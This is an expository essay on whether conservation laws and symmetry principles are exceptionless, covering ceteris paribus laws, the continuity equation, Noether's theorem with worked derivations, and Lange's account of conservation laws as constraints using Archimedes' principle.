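# Conservation laws and symmetry principles as exceptionless constraints

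## Laws that need hedging and laws that may not

A conservation law is a law of physics under which the total of some quantity, such as energy or electric charge, can change only by flow across a boundary. Physicists link these laws to symmetries, which are transformations that leave the laws of nature unchanged. A shift in time is a symmetry, for example, because an experiment obeys the same laws on Tuesday as on Monday. Most scientific laws describe what one kind of cause does when nothing interferes. Physicists have usually held that conservation laws and symmetries, along with the rule that no signal travels faster than light, restrict every process, whatever causes are at work. In *Conservation of Energy*, the physicist Feynman told his students that "there is no known exception to this law".

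Philosophers care whether laws need hedging because the answer bears on what a law of nature is. It also matters to anyone trying to prove that a machine or an AI system cannot do something. They rarely know everything about its surroundings, so a premise that holds only if nothing interferes doesn't help them much.

### Coulomb's law and the energy account

Coulomb's law gives the electric force between two charges:

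$$F = k\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{r^2}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the charges, $r$ is the distance between them and $k$ is a constant. Like charges repel, so if two small balls a metre apart each carry a charge of one microcoulomb, each pushes the other away with about 0.009 newtons, a little less than the weight of a one-gram mass. Coulomb's law alone does not determine which way they will move. They fly apart if no other force acts, but approach each other if a spring or a hand pushes them together hard enough. An article in Philosophy Now likewise notes that an experimenter can arrange surroundings in which the "repulsed" particles move closer together.

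The pair stores about 0.009 joules of electric potential energy when the balls are one metre apart, and about 0.018 joules at half a metre. If the balls start and finish at rest, whatever pushed them together must have supplied the difference of 0.009 joules, plus any energy lost to friction or radiation. We can calculate this energy without knowing whether a spring, a hand or a third charge did the pushing.

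So the prediction about motion needs a hedge, but the energy account doesn't seem to need one. Philosophers call a hedged law a *ceteris paribus* law (Latin for "other things being equal"). It holds only if other things are equal or nothing interferes, where interference is any influence on a system that the law or model in use leaves out. A strict law holds without exception and has no proviso about interference.

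Hedged laws are common outside physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) lists several, including the economic law that rising demand raises the price of a good and the medical law that lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. A hedge is harmless if anyone can write out the missing conditions, but it causes trouble if the list of conditions has no end. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless someone is hammering on one end, or a rigid casing holds it, and so on. The philosopher Marc Lange turned this into a dilemma, which Earman and Roberts (1999) set out and then attack in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*. The law is false without the hedge, but an open-ended hedge threatens to reduce it to the trivial claim that the bar will lengthen unless it doesn't.

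### The continuity equation

Judging whether a conservation law escapes the dilemma requires a more careful statement of the law than "energy is never created or destroyed". Global conservation means that the total for a whole system, or for the universe, stays the same over time. Local conservation means that the amount in any small region changes only by what flows through its surface. *Field Energy and Field Momentum*, from The Feynman Lectures on Physics, illustrates the difference with a charge that slowly fades away in one place while an equal charge grows far away, with nothing passing between them. Global conservation allows this because the total never changes, but local conservation forbids it. Relativity gives a reason to prefer the local version, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so for some of them part of the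 charge would be missing for a while.

In words, the local law says that the amount inside a region grows at the rate at which the quantity flows in through the surface, plus the rate at which any source inside creates it. In symbols:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = -\oint_S \mathbf{j}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dA \;+\; \int_V \sigma\,dV$$

$Q$ is the amount inside the volume $V$, and $S$ is the surface of that volume. The vector $\mathbf{j}$ gives the flow per unit area and time, $\mathbf{n}$ points outward from the surface (hence the minus sign, since outflow lowers the amount inside), and $\sigma$ is the rate of creation per unit volume. The equation applies to every region, however small, so it also has a version for each point of space, in which $\rho$ is the density of the quantity and $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{j}$ is the net outflow from that point:

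$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\mathbf{j} = \sigma$$

This is the continuity equation with a source term, $\sigma$, which is zero everywhere for a conserved quantity. *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (Cucu and Pitts 2019) compares this to counting the people in a room. Barring births and deaths, the number changes only when somebody walks through a door.

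The energy of light is not conserved on its own. When a lamp is switched on in a dark room, the room fills with light energy that was not there before. For the electromagnetic field alone, the source term is $-\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{j}$, where $\mathbf{E}$ is the electric field and $\mathbf{j}$ is now the electric current. This term is the rate at which matter gives energy to the field. If the total also includes the energy of the filament, the wires and the rest of the matter, its source term is zero. The University of Texas lecture notes *Local Conservation Laws of Electromagnetic Energy and Momentum* therefore give the zero-source equation for energy on the condition that the total includes all forms of energy, a condition that will cause problems later.

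Under Fick's law, from 1855, a substance diffuses at a rate proportional to the gradient of its concentration. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright points out in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* that this law needs hedging. If the temperature of a liquid mixture is also uneven, the temperature difference drives a flow of its own, known as the Soret effect, and Fick's law gives the wrong rate. The continuity equation, by contrast, applies to the same liquid without amendment, because it doesn't specify what determines $\mathbf{j}$. Whatever drives the flow, one side loses what the other side gains. For the same reason, the equation alone doesn't predict which way the substance will spread.

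### The isolation objection

Textbooks often state the law of energy conservation as the claim that the energy of an isolated system is constant. The word "isolated" looks like a hedge, and there may be no isolated systems for the law to describe. Cuffaro and Hartmann (2021) collect the reasons for thinking so in *The Open Systems View*. Nothing shields a body from gravity, and they cite a thought experiment by the mathematician Émile Borel in which moving a few grams of matter as far away as Sirius would completely change the microscopic state of a gas in a vessel on Earth within seconds. The cosmos as a whole may be the only closed system, and Cuffaro and Hartmann doubt that physics has established even this.

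The local law answers most of the objection because it doesn't require a system to be isolated. Cucu and Pitts are concerned with the human brain, because philosophers have long argued that an immaterial mind could not move a body without breaking the conservation of energy. The brain constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but the law still applies to it. The energy in the brain changes at exactly the rate at which energy crosses its boundary. An isolated system is the special case in which nothing crosses. An outside push would spoil a prediction drawn from Coulomb's law alone, but the local law includes it as a flow of energy across the boundary.

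Something does remain of the objection, and it sits in the source term. With $\sigma$ left open, the continuity equation is bookkeeping, as true of light or of the cash in a till as of energy. All the physics is in the claim that $\sigma$ is zero. Cucu and Pitts show what that claim depends on by working through a suggestion of the philosopher E. J. Lowe, who thought that a mind might act on the body by slightly altering the constants of physics, and that this would create no energy. They take a very simple field $\phi$ in one dimension of space, with a "constant" $k$ (the square of the field's mass) that may vary from place to place and from time to time. The energy density is

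$$\rho = \tfrac12\dot\phi^2 + \tfrac12\phi'^2 + \tfrac12 k\,\phi^2$$

where the dot stands for the rate of change in time and the prime for the rate of change in space. The energy flow is $j = -\phi'\dot\phi$. Put both into the continuity equation, use the field's equation of motion, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial j}{\partial x} = \tfrac12\,\phi^2\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial t}$$

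The right-hand side is a source term, which is zero wherever $k$ is constant in time and generally nonzero where $k$ changes. Lowe's minds would therefore create or destroy energy after all. Energy conservation depends on time-shift symmetry, meaning that the laws are the same from one moment to the next. This dependence is local, so if the symmetry failed inside brains but held elsewhere, energy would still be conserved elsewhere.

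This condition differs from the hedges about hammers and casings because one line of physics states it completely. It is still a condition, though, and someone who believes that something outside physics acts on the world can consistently deny it. Cucu and Pitts conclude that an appeal to energy conservation alone cannot refute such a person, and that a decent objection would have to come from studying brains. That seems right, and the need for evidence extends well beyond brains, because "The source is zero everywhere" is an empirical claim. The law's everyday usefulness supports that claim less than one might expect. Maudlin, Okon and Sudarsky (2019), in *On the Status of Conservation Laws in Physics*, note that the shortcut students use to calculate how high a thrown stone will rise would work just as well if energy were only very nearly conserved.

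Some questions about energy conservation also remain open. Even in ordinary electromagnetism, according to The Feynman Lectures on Physics, infinitely many pairs of energy density and energy flow satisfy the equations, and nobody has thought of an experiment that would pick one out. In general relativity, an exact energy total for the whole universe is generally not available. Cuffaro and Hartmann want to treat open systems as the basic ones and include the environment's influence directly in a system's own equations of motion. On that approach, there need not be a second system whose loss matches the first one's gain, so a zero source would seem to be an extra assumption.

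### Whether physics has strict laws at all

All this assumes that fundamental physics could contain a strict law. Cartwright denies it, and her argument begins with Coulomb's law and the law of gravitation. The law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and their distance. But two bodies that also carry charge do not exert that force on each other, and inside an atom the electric force is far stronger than the gravitational one. The law is therefore false as a description of the force that actually occurs. Adding "if no other forces are at work" makes it true, but then it no longer applies to the atom. Cartwright also rejects the obvious reply that each law describes one component of the force and that the components add up. On her view only the resultant force is real, and physicists add components only on paper.

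Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that she is wrong to blame the law of gravitation for false predictions of motion, because the law does not by itself specify how bodies move. To predict a motion, a physicist has to derive an equation for the particular case using assumptions that are not laws, for instance that none of the bodies carries a net charge. If the predicted motion is wrong, that assumption is at fault. They also argue that component forces can be measured, since a scale measures the gravitational force on an object even though the total force on the object is roughly zero. Lange's endless list for the heated bar can be replaced, in the vocabulary of physics, by the condition that no external stress acts on the boundary of the bar.

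This rests on Earman and Roberts's earlier distinction between a proviso without which a law would be false and a condition for applying a law that needs no proviso. An astronomer who computes planetary orbits from gravity alone assumes that no other significant force acts on the planets. That assumption is part of the calculation, not of Newton's laws. Einstein's equation relating the curvature of spacetime to matter and energy likewise has no "other things being equal" clause.

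Earman and colleagues also think hedged laws are useless as hypotheses because nobody can test them. Suppose that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and some object is an F. We can't infer whether it is a G, or even how probable that is, because other things may not be equal. If a scientist can say when other things are equal, and check that they are, that condition can replace the hedge and the law becomes strict.

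The reply seems to succeed for component forces, so Coulomb's law may itself be strict as a law about forces, even though predictions of motion drawn from it alone are unreliable. Cartwright's later argument, in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), is harder to answer. She wants to add "if nothing interferes" even to the law that force equals mass times acceleration. Her example, borrowed from Otto Neurath, is a thousand-dollar bill that the wind sweeps across St Stephen's Square in Vienna. Mechanics supplies the force of gravity on the bill but has no model of what the wind does to it. Most physicists would say that such a model exists in principle, and Cartwright asks what entitles them to say so. The successes of mechanics come from shielded laboratories and from things like aircraft, which engineers build to fit the models they already have. These successes show that the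 laws are true in their domain, but not that the domain includes everything.

The philosopher Carl Hoefer answers that the recent history and present state of physics are strong and varied evidence for universal laws. Earman and Roberts claim less than their paper's title suggests. They grant that the world might be too messy for exceptionless laws, and insist only that typical theories of fundamental physics, if true, state such laws. Cartwright could accept much of this. The two sides disagree about how far success under controlled conditions supports a claim about uncontrolled ones.

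Conservation laws are somewhat less exposed to Cartwright's doubt than the laws of motion, because physicists can write down an energy balance for a box of air around the banknote without a model of the wind's force. But her doubt can still apply, because the balance holds only if every influence on the note carries energy that physicists know how to count, and no one has checked this in St Stephen's Square. The evidence has to come from cases where somebody did check, and four questions are worth asking about each.

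1. Has the principle failed anywhere? One well-established failure ends its claim to be strict, though a narrower principle may survive.
2. In what domain does it have a definite meaning? Where a quantity has no clear definition, its conservation law has not failed, but nobody can prove anything with it there either.
3. Does it depend on which forces exist? A conservation law that would still have held had there been other kinds of interaction is a constraint, and one that holds only because each actual kind happens to obey it is a coincidence. A coincidence gives no assurance about a force that nobody has discovered yet.
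4. Could a test refute it? If physicists may always invent a new form of energy to fill a gap in the account, the law is safe from refutation for the wrong reason, and the complaint that Earman and colleagues bring against hedged laws applies to it too.

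## Noether's theorem and the link between symmetry and conservation

In the simple field that Cucu and Pitts studied, energy stayed constant as long as the "constant" $k$ did not change with time. In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether proved the general result behind this, which is that under certain conditions every continuous symmetry of a physical system has a corresponding conserved quantity. *Emmy Noether and Symmetry* (Olver, 2018) says that David Hilbert and Felix Klein had invited her to Göttingen because of a paradox in Einstein's new theory of gravity. Her paper also contains a second theorem, which bears on energy in that theory.

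Physicists knew parts of the link between symmetry and conservation a century before Noether's theorem. *Laws and meta-laws of nature* (Lange, 2007) recounts that by 1811 Joseph-Louis Lagrange had derived the conservation of energy from the absence of time in some of his formulas. In 1834 William Rowan Hamilton derived the conservation of momentum from the observation that only the relative positions of bodies matter. Noether's more general derivation starts from a quantity called the action.

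### The action and the equation of motion

Newton's mechanics works from one instant to the next, with the forces at each moment fixing the acceleration. The action belongs to a whole path. Take a body that moves along a line from one place to another in a fixed time. At each moment, subtract its potential energy $V$ from its kinetic energy. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$L = \tfrac12 m\dot x^2 - V(x)$$

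Here $m$ is the mass, $x$ is the position and $\dot x$ is the velocity. The action $S$ is the Lagrangian added up over the whole trip, as Feynman defines it for beginners in *A special lecture*:

$$S = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} L\,dt$$

Every path between two given endpoints has an action, including paths that no body would follow. According to Hamilton's principle, a body follows a path whose action is stationary, meaning that a slight change to the path doesn't change the action to first order.

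Suppose a one-kilogram puck slides two metres across frictionless ice in two seconds. At a steady one metre per second, its action is 1 joule-second. If it instead travels at $1-d$ metres per second for the first second and $1+d$ for the next, it still arrives on time, but its action is $1+d^2$. Changing the speeds by 0.1 therefore raises the action by only 0.01. The action has no term proportional to $d$, so the steady path is the stationary one, and a real puck follows it.

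In this example the stationary action is also the smallest, which is why many books speak of a principle of least action. That name is misleading, because the actual path need not have the smallest action. The lecture notes *stationary action* show this with a mass on a spring.

Hamilton's principle leads to an equation of motion in a few lines. Change the path by a small amount $\eta(t)$ that is zero at both ends. The action changes by

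$$\delta S = \int_{t_1}^{t_2}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\eta + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot x}\,\dot\eta\right)dt$$

where $\partial L/\partial x$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with position when the velocity stays fixed, and $\partial L/\partial\dot x$ is the reverse. Integrating the last term by parts moves the dot off $\eta$:

$$\delta S = \int_{t_1}^{t_2}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} - \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot x}\right)\eta\,dt$$

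This has to be zero for every choice of $\eta$, including one that differs from zero only around a single moment. So the bracket must be zero at every moment, which gives the Euler-Lagrange equation:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

For the Lagrangian above, $\partial L/\partial\dot x$ is the momentum $m\dot x$ and $\partial L/\partial x$ is the force $-dV/dx$, so the equation is Newton's second law.

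### Energy from time shifts, momentum from space shifts

A system has time-shift symmetry if the formula for its Lagrangian is the same at all times. The value of $L$ still changes as the body moves, but only because $x$ and $\dot x$ change. To see what follows, allow for a possible explicit dependence on time and work out how fast $L$ changes along the actual path:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial t} + \ddot x\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot x} + \dot x\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

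The Euler-Lagrange equation lets us replace $\partial L/\partial x$ with the time derivative of $\partial L/\partial\dot x$. The last two terms then combine into the derivative of a product:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{d}{dt}\left(\dot x\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot x}\right) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial t}$$

Collecting the total derivatives on one side gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}, \qquad E = \dot x\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot x} - L$$

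If $L$ doesn't depend explicitly on time, $E$ is constant. For the standard Lagrangian, $E = m\dot x^2 - \tfrac12 m\dot x^2 + V = \tfrac12 m\dot x^2 + V$, which is the kinetic plus the potential energy.

Momentum takes two bodies, because a single body under a force does not keep its momentum. Put masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ on a line, with a potential energy $U(x_1,x_2)$ between them. Moving both by the same distance leaves their velocities alone, so it leaves $L$ unchanged if it leaves $U$ unchanged. For a small shift, that requires

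$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_2} = 0$$

Each body has its own Euler-Lagrange equation. Adding the two gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(m_1\dot x_1 + m_2\dot x_2\right) = -\left(\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_2}\right) = 0$$

so the total momentum is constant.

### A spring whose stiffness changes

A mass of one kilogram is attached to a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 100 newtons per metre. The potential energy is $\tfrac12 kx^2$, where $x$ is now the distance from the rest position. If the mass is pulled out by 0.1 metres and released, it starts with 0.5 joules of potential energy. At the rest position, all of this energy is kinetic, so the mass moves at one metre per second. Halfway out, at 0.05 metres, 0.125 joules are potential and the other 0.375 are kinetic.

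Now let the stiffness vary with time. The Lagrangian is $L = \tfrac12 m\dot x^2 - \tfrac12 k(t)x^2$, which does depend explicitly on time, and the energy equation becomes

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \tfrac12\,\frac{dk}{dt}\,x^2$$

This has the same form as the source term in Cucu and Pitts's field. If the stiffness suddenly doubles while the mass is at full stretch, the energy jumps from 0.5 to 1 joule. If the stiffness then drops back to 100 just as the mass passes the centre, the energy doesn't change, because $x$ is zero there. The spring is now as it was at the start, but the mass swings out to 0.14 metres and has twice its original energy. A slow doubling of the stiffness, spread over many swings, would have raised the energy only to about 0.71 joules. The final energy therefore depends on the timing of the change as well as on the stiffness before and after.

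The extra half joule comes from whatever device changes the stiffness. Once the device and its power supply are included, the Lagrangian no longer depends explicitly on time, and the total energy stays constant. A Lagrangian that does depend explicitly on time usually leaves out part of the system. Energy conservation would truly fail only if the stiffness changed without a device to change it, which is the kind of change Lowe proposed for minds.

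### The theorem of 1918

Noether (1918), in *Invariant Variation Problems*, put all such derivations into one. For a single coordinate her argument is short. Write $\psi$ for the Euler-Lagrange expression:

$$\psi = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} - \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot x}$$

It is zero on an actual motion and generally not zero on other paths. If a path changes by a small amount $\delta x$, the product rule gives the change in the Lagrangian on any path, actual or not:

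$$\delta L = \psi\,\delta x + \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot x}\,\delta x\right)$$

Suppose now that the change is a symmetry. The action then stays the same apart from a contribution from the two ends of the path, so $\delta L$ must be the time derivative of some quantity $\Lambda$. Put that in and rearrange:

$$\psi\,\delta x = -\frac{dJ}{dt}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot x}\,\delta x - \Lambda$$

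On an actual motion, $\psi$ is zero, so $J$ is constant. For a space shift, $\delta x$ is 1 per unit of shift and $\Lambda$ is zero, so $J$ is the momentum. For a time shift, $\delta x$ is the velocity and $\Lambda$ is $L$, so $J$ is the energy, as *Quantum Fluctuations in Noether's Theorem* (2026) works out in the same notation.

Noether's own example is a free particle. Adding a little velocity shifts its position by $\delta x = t$. With a mass of 1, the Lagrangian $\tfrac12\dot x^2$ changes by $\dot x$, the time derivative of $x$, so $\Lambda = x$. The conserved quantity is $\dot x t - x$, the negative of the particle's position at time zero. It stays constant because the particle moves at constant velocity.

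Noether's first theorem covers any number of coordinates, and also fields, for which it yields continuity equations with no source term. If a continuous group of transformations with $\rho$ independent parameters leaves the action unchanged, there are $\rho$ conservation laws. Three conditions are built into this:

- The equations of motion come from an action.
- The symmetry belongs to that action and is continuous, so that it can be as small as one likes.
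- The motion satisfies the Euler-Lagrange equations. On a path that breaks them, $J$ need not be constant.

Classical mechanics has ten such laws for an isolated system, as Lange lists them:

| Symmetry | What stays constant | Number of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in time | Energy | 1 |
| Shift in space | Momentum | 3, one for each direction |
| Rotation | Angular momentum | 3, one for each axis |
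| Change to a steadily moving viewpoint | Velocity of the centre of mass | 3, one for each direction |

The same ten conservation laws hold in special relativity, with different formulas for energy and momentum. Electric charge is not in the table because the corresponding symmetry does not involve space or time.

### Friction and other failures of the link

A ball of one kilogram coasts sideways through a thick, uniform liquid. The drag is proportional to its speed:

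$$m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = -\gamma v$$

Neither time nor position appears in this equation, so the ball moves in the same way if an experimenter launches it an hour later or a metre further along. Yet it loses both momentum and kinetic energy. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 kilograms per second and a starting speed of two metres per second, the ball slows to 0.74 metres per second within two seconds, and its kinetic energy falls from 2 joules to 0.27. Lange gives this case in a footnote as an exception to the textbook link between symmetry and conservation.

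The ball lacks a suitable action. Drag depends on speed, so no potential energy that depends on position can produce it. *The principle of stationary action and Lagrangian for dissipative dynamics* (2026) cites a long-established result that no variational principle yields the equations of a linear system with constant friction. That is true of standard actions, but multiplying the kinetic energy by $e^{\gamma t/m}$ gives a nonstandard Lagrangian whose Euler-Lagrange equation is exactly the drag equation. This Lagrangian changes with time, so the conservation of energy doesn't follow. It does have space-shift symmetry, so the theorem provides a conserved quantity, $mv\,e^{\gamma t/m}$. But this isn't the ball's momentum, and its constancy only means that the speed decays exponentially.

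The usual remedy is to include the liquid in the system. The ball's lost energy warms the liquid, and its momentum passes to the liquid and the walls. *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (2025) makes a similar point about open systems, where the quantity that Noether's theorem provides may combine the energy of the system with that of its environment. Friction is not a fundamental force, and Lange notes that physicists commonly presume that every fundamental force comes from a potential. Energy conservation in classical mechanics depends heavily on this presumption, because Newton's second law is compatible with forces that create or destroy energy.

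Friction might suggest that the link breaks only when somebody has left something out. The physicist Eugene Wigner described an imaginary world where nothing is missing and the link breaks anyway. Shi, in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?*, sets out the case. Forces in this world produce velocity instead of acceleration, so a body stands still unless something pushes it:

$$m\dot x = -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

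The function $f$ takes the place of a potential. These laws can be the same at all times and in all directions, but they do not follow from a Lagrangian of the usual kind, and there is no conserved energy or angular momentum. The value of $f$ can only fall, at the rate $(\partial f/\partial x)^2/m$ for a single body. So even for a complete and fundamental set of laws, time-shift symmetry guarantees the conservation of energy only if the laws also have the right form.

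Even when a system has an action, Noether's theorem doesn't apply to a symmetry that belongs only to the equations of motion. Suppose we double every displacement of the mass on the spring, whose stiffness is again constant. The result is another possible motion with the same period. The same is true for any other factor, so this scaling is a continuous symmetry of the equation of motion. But doubling the displacements multiplies the action by four, so the theorem doesn't apply and no conserved quantity follows. Butterfield (2006) stresses this difference in *On Symmetry and Conserved Quantities in Classical Mechanics*. A symmetry of the action is, with one caveat, also a symmetry of the equations of motion, but the converse is false.

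Noether's theorem does not apply to discrete symmetries. Coulomb's law gives the same force if both charges change sign, and many laws are the same for a mirror image of an experiment. But these changes cannot be made in arbitrarily small steps, so there is no $\delta x$ to put into the formula for $J$. Mirror symmetry does lead to a conserved quantity in quantum mechanics, but by a different argument.

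### From conservation back to symmetry

Noether also proved the converse of her theorem. Textbooks rarely derive it, so Lange works through a simple case with two bodies on a line. The masses are again $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the potential energy is $U(x_1,x_2)$, but this time we assume that the total momentum is constant for every possible motion and ask what that implies about $U$.

By Newton's second law, the rate of change of the total momentum is the sum of the two forces:

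$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(m_1\dot x_1 + m_2\dot x_2\right) = -\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_1} - \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_2}$$

The left side is zero by assumption, so the right side is zero too, wherever the bodies are. Now shift both bodies by a small distance $a$. To first order in $a$, the potential energy becomes

$$U(x_1+a,\,x_2+a) = U(x_1,x_2) + a\left(\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_2}\right)$$

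The bracket is zero, so the shift leaves $U$ unchanged. The equations of motion are therefore the same in the new place, and repeating the small step extends the result to any distance. If a spring ties one of the bodies to a wall, the pair no longer keeps its momentum, and it also loses the symmetry because moving it along the line changes the distance to the wall.

The converse of Noether's theorem needs care because different transformations can lead to the same conserved quantity. *First part of Clausius heat theorem in terms of Noether's theorem* (2024) derives energy conservation both from a shift in time and from a matching change of position that leaves time unchanged. Luis Martínez Alonso in 1979 and Peter Olver in 1986 independently proved a stronger converse, which pairs symmetries and conservation laws one to one if we treat suitably equivalent ones as the same.

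### Whether either side explains the other

Brown and Holland (2004), in *Dynamical versus variational symmetries*, reject the explanation, often given by physicists, that momentum is conserved *because* the laws are the same everywhere. They argue that a symmetry and its conservation law are correlated, but that neither is more fundamental or explains why the other exists. In a passage that Shi quotes, they write that "the real physics is in the Euler-Lagrange equations of motion", and that symmetries and conservation laws both come from these equations. Shi compares the mathematics to a flagpole and its shadow. We can use trigonometry to calculate either length from the other, but the calculation doesn't show which one explains the other.

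One of their examples is a mass that can oscillate in two directions, $q_1$ and $q_2$. In suitable units, the standard Lagrangian is

$$L = \tfrac12\left(\dot q_1^2 + \dot q_2^2 - q_1^2 - q_2^2\right)$$

Rotating the system leaves this unchanged, and the theorem gives the conservation of angular momentum, $q_1\dot q_2 - q_2\dot q_1$. But a quite different Lagrangian yields exactly the same equations of motion:

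$$\tilde L = \dot q_1\dot q_2 - q_1 q_2$$

$\tilde L$ is symmetric under a squeeze, which stretches $q_1$ and shrinks $q_2$ by the same factor, but not under rotation. According to Brown and Holland, for $\tilde L$ the conservation of angular momentum corresponds to the squeeze rather than to rotation.

Shi objects that the quantity belonging to the squeeze isn't angular momentum, because the two Lagrangians define momentum differently.

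Written in positions and velocities, though, this quantity is again $q_1\dot q_2 - q_2\dot q_1$, the ordinary angular momentum, so Brown and Holland's reading of the example seems right. But the example doesn't prove that the choice of Lagrangian is arbitrary. Under $\tilde L$, time-shift symmetry conserves $\dot q_1\dot q_2 + q_1q_2$, which is not the energy of the mass. Shi also reports, from the work of Morandi and colleagues, who introduced the example, that the two Lagrangians describe different systems in quantum mechanics.

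Brown (2020) later added that physicists have good practical reasons to start from symmetries, even if these reasons don't make symmetries the deeper explanation. Lange accepts that Noether's theorem can't settle whether symmetries explain conservation laws, because it allows each to be derived from the other, and because Lagrange and Hamilton were explaining conservation laws by symmetries long before the theorem existed. He asks instead whether the symmetries would still have held if the forces had been different. If so, they may be laws that constrain other laws.

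## Archimedes' principle derived twice: constraints, coincidences and laws about laws

According to Archimedes' principle, a liquid pushes a submerged body upward with a force equal to the weight of the liquid the body displaces. Physicists can derive this from the pressure of the liquid or from the conservation of energy. In *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, Lange (2011) compares the two derivations to determine when a conservation law explains a result and when it is only a convenient way to calculate it. His answer depends on whether energy conservation would still have held if nature had contained other forces. Whether it would have also bears on how far physicists can trust the law where unknown forces may act.

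### The two derivations

Suppose that the liquid is incompressible, has no internal friction and stands still in its container. Consider a small cube of it with sides of length $s$ and its base at height $z$. The liquid below pushes up on the base with a force $s^2P(z)$, where $P$ is the pressure, and the liquid above pushes down on the top with a force $s^2P(z+s)$. The cube weighs $s^3\rho g$, where $\rho$ is the density of the liquid and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Since the cube doesn't move, the forces balance:

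$$s^2P(z) - s^2P(z+s) = s^3\rho g$$

Dividing by $s^3$ and letting $s$ shrink to zero gives the rate at which pressure falls with height:

$$\frac{dP}{dz} = -\rho g$$

Suppose an upright cylinder of height $h$, whose top and bottom each have area $A$, is submerged in a liquid. The pressure at the bottom exceeds the pressure at the top by $\rho g h$, and the sideways forces cancel, so the net upward force is $\rho g h A$. The displaced liquid has volume $Ah$, so its weight is also $\rho g h A$. For a cylinder 20 centimetres tall with a base of 100 square centimetres, submerged in water, the pressure difference is 1,960 pascals and the force is 19.6 newtons. The cylinder displaces two litres of water, which also weigh 19.6 newtons.

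The energy derivation doesn't mention pressure. Pull the cylinder slowly upward through a distance $d$, with a force $F$ that is just large enough. This takes an amount of work $Fd$. The cylinder, of mass $M_b$, gains potential energy $M_b g d$. Liquid flows down to fill the space it leaves, as if a parcel of liquid with the cylinder's size and shape, and mass $M_p$, had sunk by the same distance. There is no friction, so all the work goes into potential energy:

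$$Fd = M_b g d - M_p g d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = M_b g - M_p g$$

Without the liquid, the force would be $M_b g$. The liquid therefore supplies the difference, $M_p g$, which is the weight of the displaced parcel. If the cylinder has a mass of five kilograms, lifting it takes 49 newtons in a vacuum but 29.4 newtons under water. Raising it half a metre under water takes 14.7 joules, because the cylinder gains 24.5 joules of potential energy and the water loses 9.8.

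Many philosophers would say that only the pressure derivation explains the buoyant force, because it describes what causes the force. The physicist Bernard Leroy disagreed, writing in 1985 that the energy derivation takes the mystery out of buoyancy. Lange points out that the pressure derivation makes it look like luck that the force equals the weight of the displaced liquid. The height comes from the pressure difference between top and bottom, the area from the surfaces on which the pressure acts, and the density from the rate at which pressure changes with depth, and these factors happen to multiply to that weight. The energy derivation includes the displaced liquid from the start, as the parcel that sinks while the body rises.

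### One law or a long list

Lange then raises a challenge to the energy derivation, which uses only the fact that gravity conserves energy. Perhaps the general conservation law is just a long conjunction of the facts that gravitational interactions conserve energy, that electric ones do, and so on, and that there are no other kinds. Most of these clauses have nothing to do with buoyancy, and Lange argues that an irrelevant clause spoils an explanation. For example, Coulomb's law explains the force between two charges, but the conjunction of Coulomb's law and Newton's law of gravitation doesn't, even though the force also follows from the conjunction.

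Keeping only the clause about gravity would not help much. The law of gravitational force explains why gravity conserves energy, so the energy derivation would rely indirectly on that force law.

Lange's answer begins with the pressure derivation's assumption that the liquid stands still. Newton's second law would allow an additional force that drags some of the liquid down and pushes the rest up, so that it starts to circulate by itself. We could try to explain why there is no such force by checking each known force in turn. But each force law would give a separate reason why its force doesn't make the liquid circulate, and it would be a coincidence that none of them does.

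Energy conservation could supply a single reason. In a uniform liquid, an identical parcel replaces each one that moves, so circulation leaves the potential energy the same, and the kinetic energy would have no source. This explains the missing force only if the conservation law doesn't depend on which forces exist. In Lange's terms, the law has to be a constraint, which would have held under other kinds of interaction too, rather than a coincidence.

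In *There sweep great general principles which all the laws seem to follow*, Lange (2012) compares this to two judges who each sentence someone to more than five years for possessing 100 kilograms of marijuana. If a statute sets a minimum of five years, the statute explains why both sentences are that long. An account of how each judge weighed the seriousness of the crime would give the wrong reason.

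A constraint can also connect cases that involve different forces. A loop of rope hung over a block doesn't start sliding round and round. Simon Stevin used a similar fact about a loop of chain in 1586 to derive the law of the inclined plane. The forces inside a rope may differ from those inside a liquid, but if energy conservation is a constraint, it explains the behavior of both in the same way.

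For real liquids, which contain heat, the argument needs a second general principle. Energy conservation alone would allow a tank of water to cool slightly and start circulating with the energy released. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out.

Lange leaves open whether energy conservation is a constraint. He calls this "a matter for science, not metaphysics, to decide", and argues only that a theory of laws should allow for both possibilities.

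### Necessity as stability

Lange's general account of laws gives a clearer meaning to "it would still have held." Presumably every gold cube is smaller than a cubic mile, but this is an accident, since a larger one might have existed if Bill Gates had wanted it. It is a law that nothing accelerates from rest to beyond the speed of light, and this would still have been true if the Stanford Linear Accelerator had been running at full power.

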